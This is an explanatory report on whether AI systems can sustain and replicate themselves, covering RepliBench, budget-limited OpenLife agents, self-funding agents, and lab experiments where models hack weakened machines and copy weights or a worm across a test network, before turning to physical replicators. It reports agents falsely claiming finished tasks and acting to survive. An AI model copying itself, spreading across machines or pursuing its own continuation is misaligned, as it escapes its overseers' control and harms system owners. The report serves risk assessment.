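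The models could rent computers from cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy model weights out of systems with simple security. They had trouble passing the identity checks that financial services require and setting up agents that would keep running reliably. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when tested on only the hardest versions. These scores overstate how reliably the model succeeds, because they measure the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time scores 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 per cent.

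In a web summary also titled *RepliBench*, AISI noted that some models failed for odd reasons. Some reported finishing a task when they had done nothing, and some stopped early. Others identified the setting as simulated and refused to continue. Such failures mean that a score can understate what a model can do. AISI also pointed out that the tests are better evidence of inability than of ability. A model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but a model that can do each of them separately may still fail to do them in sequence.

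AISI published newer figures in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. On 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The best models were still better at obtaining money and computers than at setting up copies on those computers and keeping access to them. To replicate in real conditions, a model would have to complete several steps in a row without being detected. A hypothetical agent with a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four steps, and one try at each, would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time.

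In late November 2026, AISI's blog listed no newer RepliBench results. It did report that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, so the 2025 scores are probably well below what current models could achieve.

RepliBench tests whether a model can obtain or keep something when a tester tells it to, while the withdrawal test checks whether a system, without instructions, restores what it has lost. A model could do well on RepliBench and still do nothing as its server's lease ran out.

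### Six agents on a budget

A Japanese group has tried something closer to the withdrawal test, with money as the resource that runs out. *OpenLife* (2026), by Masumori, Doi and colleagues, describes six agents that the group released onto the internet without assigned tasks. They ran on different language models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT and a smaller local model. Each agent had tools, a long-term memory, access to a shared chat and a timer that woke it at intervals. Every use of the model cost money from a limited budget, and the researchers counted an empty budget as death.

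The starting balance of $600 ran out before any agent earned enough to keep going. From 9 May 2026 the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day, and the project was still running in mid-June, after about twelve weeks. The agents therefore survived because the researchers gave them more money.

Around day 79, an agent called sami collected its essays into a short book and put it up for sale on a payment platform. On day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5, which would cover eight hours of the allowance. The researchers count this as the first income an OpenLife agent earned on its own.

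The agents did better at maintaining their memory. Each time an agent woke up, it read its earlier notes and revised them for the next session. This is a small loop of self-maintenance, because the notes shape the behaviour that produces the next notes. At first the timer was set to five minutes, and sami spent most of its daily budget on waking up, reading its notes and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

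The agents constantly had trouble getting access to websites, which are built for humans with phone numbers. Several sites blocked them or suspended their accounts. The researchers created accounts for the agents and repaired failures, and a seventh agent applied code changes under human oversight. The agents adapted in some ways. After mass posting brought little response, they switched to more distinctive writing and building relationships. One agent, liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. The agents then began to record how much they trusted each contact. They also devised a plan for moving an encrypted copy of an agent to a new computer, but only after the group had agreed that the old computer was dead.

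Masumori and colleagues attribute the lack of income partly to the agents' design and partly to the fact that agents have almost no way to earn money online. They also noticed that a model that is good at solving the problems people give it is much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep it going. This may be the project's most important result, but it comes from an uncontrolled run of six agents. The researchers kept changing the software, and in late April they removed a standing instruction against self-preservation. The agents also ran on models weaker than the best of late 2026.

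### Agents that pay for their own computing

An agent that pays its own way has to earn at least as much as it spends. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write this condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected income over some period, such as a week. Its costs over the same period come from running the model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating work that failed.

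Sami published its own accounts on day 75, before the book sale. In *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost*, samiopenlife reported spending about $2,370 on model use and earning $50, from an early software project. Its income covered roughly 2 per cent of that one cost. The spending figure doesn't match the published budget, which was $600 plus $15 a day from 9 May, or about $1,000 by day 75. The agent was far from breaking even on either figure.

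The best-documented agent with substantial money of its own comes from Spore.fun, an experiment that began in December 2024. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) followed the experiment for four months. Each agent issued a meme coin, a cryptocurrency token whose price depends mostly on attention, and promoted it on the social network X. Money from the coin paid for computing inside protected hardware, which prevents even the machine's owner from reading or changing the program. An agent could produce offspring if its coin reached a market value of $500,000, and had to delete itself if the coin fell short within a set time, such as 14 days.

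Hu and Rong report that the self-funding worked as designed. On 18 May 2025 the original agent had $114,072 in its wallet, but its 13 recorded descendants were all gone. The income came from people speculating on the coins and could vanish when they lost interest. Automated traders wiped out the first generation by buying up new coins the moment they appeared. The developers had to write new code to protect later generations. X could suspend an agent's account, and the developers had a switch that could end any agent. On the withdrawal test, the original agent obtained its own money and computing but depended on others for repair and access. Its survival is also weak evidence of self-maintenance, because an agent with that much money could run for a long time without earning anything.

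Claims about a more recent project, Automaton, are harder to check. Its creator, Sigil Wen, designed it as software for agents that earn money, pay for their own servers and copy themselves. The rule on the project's code page is "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which Wen said that thousands of agents were already running on their own and could use up $1,000 of server credit within minutes. This claim is about spending and does not show that any of them broke even. Wen also reported on the code page having bought more servers for the project, so a person still supplied the hardware.

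An article by Tiphis in *Surviving as an AI Agent* is written in the voice of an agent called Fortune Cat and describes more than 230 hours on the same service. The agent reportedly pays for its own computing in a digital currency tied to the dollar. The account is pseudonymous and covers less than ten days, and it doesn't show how much a person helped or whether the money came from earnings or an initial deposit.

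Qu and colleagues also cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They mention a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or about $168 a week, so an agent that earned that much while running on this model might just cover its costs. One good week would not show that the income could last, and in April 2026 they judged that evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods was still limited.

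One reason Qu and colleagues gave has since weakened. They cited a success rate of 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for a newer model, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Agents can now do much more work that people would pay for. But agents on the index are given their projects, whereas the OpenLife agents had to find customers, keep their accounts open and collect the money, and they mostly failed at those tasks.

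An agent that ran in only one place would be easy to stop, even if it made a steady profit. Qu and colleagues point out that whoever controls the host computer can switch the agent off, however much money it has. The agent could not then spend that money on a new server, so to survive it would need a working copy already running somewhere else.

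## Testing copying: does it make copies that copy again?

A second copy protects an agent against losing its server, but if that copy cannot make another, the line ends there, as a mule's does. To spread, a system has to make working copies that can also make working copies.

A weights file sitting on a disk does not meet the first requirement. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines self-replication as creating "a running, separated copy" with the same functionality as the original. "Separated" means that the copy would keep running if the original stopped.

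A copy that runs may still be unable to copy itself. Even if its weights are identical to its parent's, an agent's abilities also depend on its harness, its permissions and its computer. A copy that has no tool for moving files, for example, may answer questions well but never reproduce. The surest test is to leave the copy alone and see whether it makes another. AISI's RepliBench includes a check of this kind, a task called Recursive Replication, in which the copy must be able to do the same task.

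Testing several generations also matters because a chain of copies is more likely to break the longer it gets. If each copy gets one attempt and succeeds with probability p, the chance of an unbroken chain of n generations is pⁿ. For three generations, that is about 51 per cent when p = 0.8 and under 3 per cent when p = 0.3. Copies that can try repeatedly will do better.

### Four questions about any replication claim

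Journalists have used the phrase "self-replicating AI" for experiments that have little in common. Four questions help to tell them apart.

1. Who gave the order? Researchers usually tell the system to copy itself, so a success shows what it can do when told to. The second copy needs an order too, which may come from its parent or from a person.
2. Who supplied the tools and the target machines? A good harness can do much of the work, and an undefended machine is easier to copy to than a defended one.
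3. What exactly did the system copy? It may have copied its weights, its harness, its instructions or only some of these. The weights may also belong to a different model.
4. How many generations ran? A parent that makes eight copies has produced one generation. If each copy makes the next, eight copies are eight generations.

WannaCry, a worm that spread in 2017, shows that a program with no intelligence can pass the copying test outside a laboratory. Its makers wrote the order to copy itself, and the tools for doing so, into its code. It copied its whole program onto ordinary computers whose owners had not installed an update that had been available for months, and the copies then searched for more machines. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) notes that WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's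 National Health Service.

### First copies in the laboratory

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published two studies of language models that copy themselves. In the first, from December 2024, they gave two open-weight models ten trials each. The website AI Democratic Governance reports that Meta's Llama 3.1-70B succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B in 90 per cent. Ten trials are enough to show that both models could copy themselves, but not how reliably. The results are compatible with a true success rate of about 19 to 81 per cent for Llama and above about 55 per cent for Qwen.

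The 2025 study by Pan and colleagues covered 32 models, again with ten trials each, and 11 succeeded at least once. The smallest successful models had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) and can run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with size, from 10 per cent at 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent at 123 billion. Some of the other 21 models may also have been capable, because a model with a true success rate of 10 per cent has a 35 per cent chance of failing all ten trials (0.9¹⁰).

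The researchers told the models to copy themselves but didn't tell them how. Each model's harness prompted it to plan three steps ahead. The target device had only basic software, so the model had to work out what was missing and install it. It then had to transfer its weights and the harness, start the model, and start the agent program that would pass instructions to it. In some trials, Pan and colleagues made the task harder by restricting the network, removing software or leaving too little disk space, and some attempts still succeeded.

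Their definition requires a copy that could itself replicate, but the trials did not test this. A trial counted as a success once the model and the agent program were running on the target device and answering queries. The copy had the same weights and program as the original, so it could probably have copied itself again, but the published success rates cover only first copies. The target was a container, an isolated software environment on a physical server, so the copy ran as a separate program but not necessarily on a separate machine.

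OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on replication tasks and concluded that the risk was minimal, although Pan and colleagues note that those models ranked above all of theirs on many public leaderboards. Pan and colleagues attribute the different results partly to harnesses, which the companies had not described in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Differences between the tasks probably contributed too. The companies were mainly concerned with autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), in which an agent acquires resources, copies itself and adjusts to new circumstances without human help. At Fudan, the researchers provided the computer, so the models did not have to find or pay for one.

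### From machine to machine

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, made the task harder in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. An agent had to get into another computer on its own and set up a working model there, along with a copy of its harness and instructions. The researchers had given each target machine a weakness for the agent to find.

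Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts while running on a single data-centre chip. A larger relative, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, succeeded in between 6 and 19 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 33 per cent, but both installed Qwen's weights instead of their own, which their makers do not release.

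The improvement over time is probably more informative than any single rate. Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that within 12 months Anthropic's models had gone from 6 to 81 per cent on this task and OpenAI's from 0 to 33 per cent. Easy targets raise the success rates of older and newer models alike, so they cannot easily explain a rise of that size. They do make the 81 per cent rate weaker evidence of how the models would perform against better-defended machines.

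Palisade's conditions were favourable in other ways too. The website Live in the Future lists an explicit order to replicate, ready-made tools, target machines suited to running a model, and a harness that carried out commands without human approval. The experiment went beyond a first copy. According to the news site The Slop, Qwen3.6-27B spread across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India after receiving one instruction. No person had to repeat the order, because each copy carried the instructions with it. The researchers stopped it after three stages, with the last copy still running.

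Guan and colleagues, a group led from the University of Toronto, recorded the longest chains of copies in 2026, when they released an AI worm they had built into a sealed test network. The network had 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices, all with weaknesses common in real companies. In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm gained control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. The chains reached 5.1 generations on average and seven at most.

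This worm used an open-weight model that fits on one graphics chip. Guan and colleagues think earlier tests underrated such models because the models can reason well enough but have too little knowledge. Their harness made up for this by supplying technical information when the model needed it. People built the harness, but the worm copied it along with itself, so later generations did not need people to supply it.

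Only infected machines with a suitable chip ran their own copy of the model. Weaker machines ran just the agent program and sent its queries to a stronger infected machine, so a copy on a weak machine could not function if it lost contact with every stronger one. The figure of 20.4 copies therefore overstates the number of independent replicators, although the worm had no single centre whose removal would have stopped it.

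### Onto household devices

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). Zhou and Freeman wrote that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They based this on several separate experiments, which news reports often treated as one.

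One experiment tested whether cheap hardware could run a capable model. The researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, so they split it across all 15. It ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, which means a 100-word paragraph would take about six minutes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, Anthropic estimates that a model this slow would need 71 to 150 hours to set itself up on new devices.

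Another experiment tested copying on a closed network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The researchers placed an agent on one computer, and it had to reach the others, transfer files and start a working model on each. When the agent used the open-weight model GLM-5.2, it reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model tested completed the sequence.

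But GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. As Tom's Hardware explains, it has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so the imitation devices could not hold it. It ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. None of the models small enough to fit on the devices could reliably direct the copying. They could ask a larger model for help, but did not use it effectively.

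Zhou and Freeman's definition of replication includes repeating the process from the new device. *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, describes this as the last of their five steps. None of the eight machines could have repeated the process if someone had switched off GLM-5.2's server.

The third result concerns whether copies can learn from one another. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, tried to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware and left notes for later copies of itself. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that success rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. Centrum.cz gives a range of 61 to 84 per cent for the later generations, so 84 per cent is the best result, not a typical one. The test covered only the setup step,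 not the whole copying cycle. Even so, notes could make a copy better at reproducing than its parent, without any change to the weights.

Models that fit on one cheap device can be much less capable than these. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a one-billion-parameter model on a small home computer with four gigabytes of memory and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. This was one informal trial, but it suggests that a model small enough to run on such a device may not be able to plan a long task.

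The table sets the four questions against the experiments.

| Experiment | Who gave the order | Tools and targets | What the system copied | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Researchers, with no procedure | Researchers supplied a harness and a target device | Its own weights and harness | One |
| Palisade, open-weight model | Researchers once, then each parent | Researchers supplied a harness and weakened machines | Its own weights, harness and instructions | Three stages, until researchers stopped it |
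| Palisade, closed models | Researchers | The same | Qwen's weights, with the agent's harness and instructions | The success rates are for the first step |
| Guan and colleagues | Researchers, at the start | Researchers supplied a detailed harness and a network with common weaknesses | The harness, and the model where the machine could run it | Up to seven |
| Zhou and Freeman, GLM-5.2 | Researchers | Researchers supplied a harness and machines that needed no login | A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B | None independent of GLM-5.2's server |

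### What the critics dispute

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to show what the headline announced. Nolan reports that he objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread, launched them with their own testing software, and left the target machines open. According to the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), he concluded that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency.

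The objection about orders is correct, but it matters only for whether a system would copy itself unasked. It gives little reason to think the system is safe, because a criminal could give the same order.

Easily breached targets are a more serious limitation. Zhou and Freeman acknowledged this by calling their result an upper bound on what would happen in the real world. The same objection applies to Palisade. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares many such test environments to "soft jelly" and expects results to look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Guan and colleagues used more realistic weaknesses but chose not to design their worm to avoid detection, so their results show little about how it would fare against people looking for it. Household devices may be closer to the test conditions than company networks.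 Centrum.cz notes that some cheap television boxes leave the factory as weakly protected as Anthropic's test machines.

In a post that Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026) reproduces, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, called the work interesting engineering but said it was not yet evidence of AI worms spreading on their own through the real world. The television boxes ran a model that did not spread, while a separate model running elsewhere directed the spreading. Nobody has shown a model that can both run on the boxes and direct the spreading. Zhou and Freeman agree that they do not have a complete replicator, and their warning rests on a forecast. By their own rough estimate, a small model should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company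 EquiStamp, told Engadget that he would have expected serious cause for worry around the summer of 2027, only months later.

Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied computer worms since the early 2000s, doubts how new the threat is. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he points to Mirai, malware that was already running on routers and cameras with different kinds of chip in 2016. People had to adapt Mirai to each new kind of chip, and a model could take over that work. Bailey thinks this would change the economics of attack and defence rather than produce new kinds of attack. He also thinks Anthropic did not demonstrate this change convincingly.

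Guan and colleagues provide the best reply to the claim that worms have always made copies that copy again. A conventional worm exploits a fixed list of weaknesses, so defenders can stop it by fixing those. Their worm worked out a different approach for each machine, so fixing one weakness would have left it other routes. It also exploited three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training had ended. Conventional worms are still much faster, though. Tom's Hardware notes that they can reach tens of thousands of machines in minutes, while a model on television boxes would take days to set up a single copy.

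### What "self" means when the copy is a different model

"Self-replication" is a useful term only if the copy includes whatever does the copying. On a looser definition, nearly everything people make replicates. *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, an essay by the mathematical biologist alexwasburne, argues that tools have always replicated through humans. Its example is obsidian blades, whose descendants include swords, scalpels and butter knives. But a knife does none of the work of making the next knife. Popular open-weight models have also spread through humans, who download them.

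A system replicates itself if its copy contains whatever carried out the copying, or can obtain it without the original's help. The copy can get files from elsewhere, so an agent that downloads a fresh set of its own weights to make a copy has still reproduced. To check, an investigator can switch off the original and any special servers the researchers provided, then see whether the newest copy continues to copy itself.

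Closed models fail this test even if their harness spreads, which is why Pan and colleagues left them out. An agent that runs on a company's model can copy its harness to a hundred computers, but every copy still sends its requests to that company and stops working if the company cuts off access. The harness is then a replicator whose host includes the company's server.

When Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen, it made a new agent with its own harness and instructions but another model's weights. Opus did not reproduce, because the new agent could not do what Opus had just done as well as Opus did. This first step was more like a factory producing a machine than a parent producing a child. Only later copying, done by the Qwen agents themselves, would be self-replication.

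The chance of repeated copying depends on which model is installed. If Opus installs Qwen3.6-27B, each agent gets one attempt, and the success rates Palisade measured stay the same, the chance of three generations is 0.81 × 0.33 × 0.33, or about 9 per cent. If Opus could copy itself, the chance would be 0.81³, or about 53 per cent. Quoting the 81 per cent as a rate of self-replication therefore applies Opus's success rate to descendants that are much less capable.

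Copies are hard to count when a model is split across several machines. Bailey calls Anthropic's use of "self-replicating" "somewhat of a misnomer", partly because of this splitting. The 15 television boxes together held one copy of Gemma 4, so infecting one more box would not have produced another copy. Counting infected devices could therefore overstate the number of replicators fifteenfold. The count for Guan and colleagues' worm needs a similar correction, because some infected machines relied on others for their reasoning.

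What counts as the self also determines what people would have to switch off. Shutting down one server would have ended Anthropic's test. If a closed model started a line of open-weight agents, its maker could block the account to stop it from starting more, but the agents already running would not need it.

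## Testing construction: how much of itself can a physical machine build?

All the copies described so far ran on computers that people had made. An AI agent that copies itself doesn't create new servers, so the existing hardware limits how many copies can run. A machine that built its own body would not have this limit, as long as it could find the materials.

How much a machine achieves by building a copy of itself depends on what it starts with. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA study, mentions a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another robot to make it work. In a sense the first robot has reproduced, but whoever made the rest of the second robot did nearly all the work. The report then lists increasingly difficult achievements: a machine that copies itself from finished parts, one that needs only feedstock such as metal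 bars and plates, and one that needs only raw materials. To test a machine, an investigator should find the simplest inputs from which it can build a working copy, and then check whether the copy can do the same.

### A factory that builds factories

In the summer of 1980, NASA brought scientists and engineers to the University of Santa Clara in California for ten weeks, and a team of four designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a calculation from a 1979 NASA workshop that shows why the idea was attractive. If 100 tons of machinery on the Moon made only solar cells, producing a million tons of them would take 6,000 years. If the machinery could also copy itself, it would take less than 20 years.

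The team's factory starts as a 100-ton "seed". Mining robots dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant separates it into useful materials, and other machines turn these into parts and assemble them. A roof of solar cells powers the factory. Each year the seed would make another 100 tons of its own components. Freitas and Zachary (1981) explain that 100 tons is very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and that some equipment, such as the chemical plant, can't shrink much further. They picked a copying time of one year as a trial value and called their figures for the components crude estimates. The design sketches how such a factory might work but does not prove that 100 tons would be enough.

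The team divided closure into three parts. The factory must be able to handle matter in every way needed to build a copy, generate enough energy, and control the whole process. For matter, it has to make every kind of part, and make enough of each fast enough.

Material closure is the share of its own mass that a factory can produce from its surroundings. To estimate it, the team calculated how much soil the factory would have to process to obtain each chemical element:

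Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Rₙ is the number of kilograms of soil needed to supply the element n in one kilogram of factory. Oₙ is the element's share of the factory's mass, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction of it that the chemical plant recovers, which the team assumed was 0.93.

Suppose a factory is 50 per cent iron and 1 per cent copper. The study's figures for lunar soil are 13.2 per cent iron and 14.4 parts per million copper. Each kilogram of factory requires about 4 kilograms of soil for its iron (0.5 / (0.93 × 0.132)) and about 750 kilograms for its copper (0.01 / (0.93 × 0.0000144)). Processing only 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory would supply all the iron but only about half a per cent of the copper.

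The team added up the elements for three possible compositions of the factory.

| Assumed composition | Number of elements | Soil needed per kilogram of factory for 100% closure |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own estimate for the lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |
| The average mix of non-fuel materials that Americans used in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The materials that US industry consumed in 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 kg |

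All three passed 90 per cent closure with 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. Obtaining the rest took ten to a thousand times as much soil, because the remaining elements are rare on the Moon. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to make 90 to 95 per cent of the factory on the Moon and import the rest from Earth as "vitamins".

These figures cover only chemical elements. A factory with plenty of silicon still has to turn it into computer chips, which is much harder than making a steel beam. Freitas and Zachary cite studies of other space factories that estimated closure at 90 to 96 per cent. The missing items were mostly light but difficult to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

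Precision parts are hard to add because the machines that make them contain further parts that the factory can't make. Suppose that a factory lacks N parts, and that the equipment for making each one brings in r new missing parts on average. The total number of parts it must learn to make is

N + Nr + Nr² + … = N / (1 − r), if r is less than 1.

With 100 missing parts, the total is 200 if r = 0.5 and 1,000 if r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. Freitas and Zachary state the same condition and add that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

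Freitas and Merkle argue that full material closure must be possible because the manufacturing system of the United States already achieves it. That system covers a continent and needs millions of people to run and repair it, so it doesn't show that a small factory could do the same without them. NASA's new leadership chose not to fund the lunar project after the change of administration in 1981.

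### Why 95 per cent closure is not nearly enough

Suppose a lunar factory makes 95 per cent of its own mass and imports the other 5 per cent from Earth. It starts at 100 tons and doubles every year.

| Year | Factory at the start of the year | Mass added during the year | Imports during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 tons | 100 tons | 5 tons |
| 2 | 200 tons | 200 tons | 10 tons |
| 5 | 1,600 tons | 1,600 tons | 80 tons |
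| 6 | 3,200 tons | 3,200 tons | 160 tons |
| 10 | 51,200 tons | 51,200 tons | 2,560 tons |

Imports are a fixed share of the mass the factory adds each year, so they double as that mass doubles. In the tenth year, the factory needs more than 25 times the original seed's weight in imports. If rockets can deliver only 100 tons a year, the factory stops doubling in the sixth year and can then add at most 2,000 tons a year.

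Better closure delays this limit less than one might expect. A factory with 99.9 per cent closure needs only a fiftieth of the imports but would still reach the 100-ton limit in the eleventh year. Only complete closure removes the limit, and even then the factory could run out of soil, space or sunlight.

Whoever supplies the last 5 per cent can therefore stop the factory from growing without destroying any of it. The existing machines would keep running until they needed spare parts the factory couldn't make. Closure by mass is also a poor measure of how important the missing parts are, because a robot that lacks a one-gram chip can be 99.99 per cent complete by mass and still not work.

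### Frog cells that gather more frog cells

Xenobots are small clusters of living frog cells that can assemble copies of themselves. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues let stem cells from frog embryos stick together in balls of about 3,000 cells. Over several days the balls grew cilia, tiny moving hairs that let them swim. The researchers then put 12 of them in a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells.

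As the balls swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells could develop into new swimming balls over five days. The researchers moved these offspring to a fresh dish with more loose cells, where they could make piles of their own. In a control experiment without swimming balls, the loose cells formed no offspring, so the parents' movement was necessary.

The process ran for one generation in four of the five trials and for two in the other. Each generation was smaller and less numerous than the one before, until the offspring were too small to swim and replication stopped. Kriegman and colleagues then used a computer program to look for a better shape. The program simulated many shapes, kept and varied the successful ones, and eventually arrived at a C shape, whose opening collects cells more effectively. Real clusters made in this shape averaged three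 generations in three trials, with a maximum of four. But their offspring were ordinary balls, so they did not inherit the improvement.

Xenobots make copies that make further copies for a few generations, but they are far from material closure. They gather loose cells that already contain the machinery to live, stick to others and grow cilia. These parts are more like the robot that is complete except for a fuse than like lunar soil. The researchers also had to collect the cells from embryos, change the liquid and move the offspring. The line ends without new stem cells, and the clusters fall apart after 10 to 14 days, when their stored energy runs out.

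### Runaway nanomachines

A machine that could build itself from common materials would not have this weakness. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that molecule-sized machines might copy themselves out of control and consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology later called it unlikely but possible in *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology*.

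Drexler had come to think that such machines were unnecessary. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, the Center's director of research, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Drexler (2004) explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that they had argued that systems that don't replicate themselves can manufacture things with molecular precision more simply and efficiently. The tiny machines could be fixed inside a factory, like tools on a production line, and would not need to move around, feed on natural materials or carry instructions for copying themselves.

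Such a factory could still make more factories. The Center imagined one that would fit on a table and produce its duplicate in an hour. Production could then grow very fast, but people could stop it by cutting off the factory's power or chemicals. Drexler and Phoenix argue that manufacturers can therefore have rapid growth without building anything that lives freely in the environment. This removes the main commercial reason for making a runaway replicator, but it wouldn't stop somebody who wanted one as a weapon. Their argument also doesn't cover biology, where free-living replicators already exist.

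### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life because all the molecules would have to reverse at once, and evolution works in small steps. Scientists, however, might eventually make one in a laboratory.

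In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Some of the scientists had hoped to create such bacteria themselves. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to eat it. The scientists could not rule out that it would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

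A mirror bacterium would pass every biological test in this report. It would maintain itself, divide, build its whole body from nutrients around it, and evolve as it spread. But ordinary bacteria pass the same tests, and most are harmless. The mirror version would be dangerous, even without intelligence or a goal of harming anyone, because much of what normally limits the spread of bacteria might not work on it. This supports Hossaini's claim that a mindless system could spread like an invasive species, though the system here would be a bacterium rather than a robot.

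The warning is based on inference, since nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but some of the evidence is experimental. For example, mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis uncertain and say that most of them were sceptical at first. They also doubt that safeguards would be enough. A bacterium designed to depend on a laboratory nutrient might evolve to do without it, or someone might deliberately remove the safeguard. Drugs and other countermeasures could protect some people and crops, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

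Adamala and colleagues estimated that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away. *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports estimates of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps prove difficult. In it, Jack Szostak, one of the 38, says only that mirror life is probably some way off. The group recommended banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, while allowing most work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines. It planned meetings for 2025 to examine the findings and discuss what rules to adopt, and *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* lists the National University of Singapore among the hosts.

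### What AI would need to sustain its own hardware

AI systems can already do much of the work of writing software, but they can't yet make the computers that run it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a milestone for AI self-sufficiency in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. An AI population would reach it if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died, which amounts to complete closure for AI.

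To survive, such a population would have to run its power stations, repair its buildings and replace failed chips. To grow, it would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power sources. With current technology, robots would have to do all the physical work, and other robots would have to build and repair them.

Today people do a large part of this. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current AI population, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee agreed with her in a 2026 debate. She can only guess because nobody has mapped which jobs in the supply chain still need humans, and she would like someone to do so. Building the data centres also takes skilled tradespeople, and CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* treats their supply as one of the critical issues for American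 AI policy.

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that removing all humans from any major sector of the economy would still reduce its output to zero. Tractors and harvesters have made farms far more productive, but they would stand idle without people. High productivity is therefore poor evidence of closure. Cotra calls the first point at which machines could produce anything at all by themselves "adequacy", and they have not reached it in the production of AI hardware.

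One reason is the shortage of capable robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base. Most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing because the machines could do little useful work.

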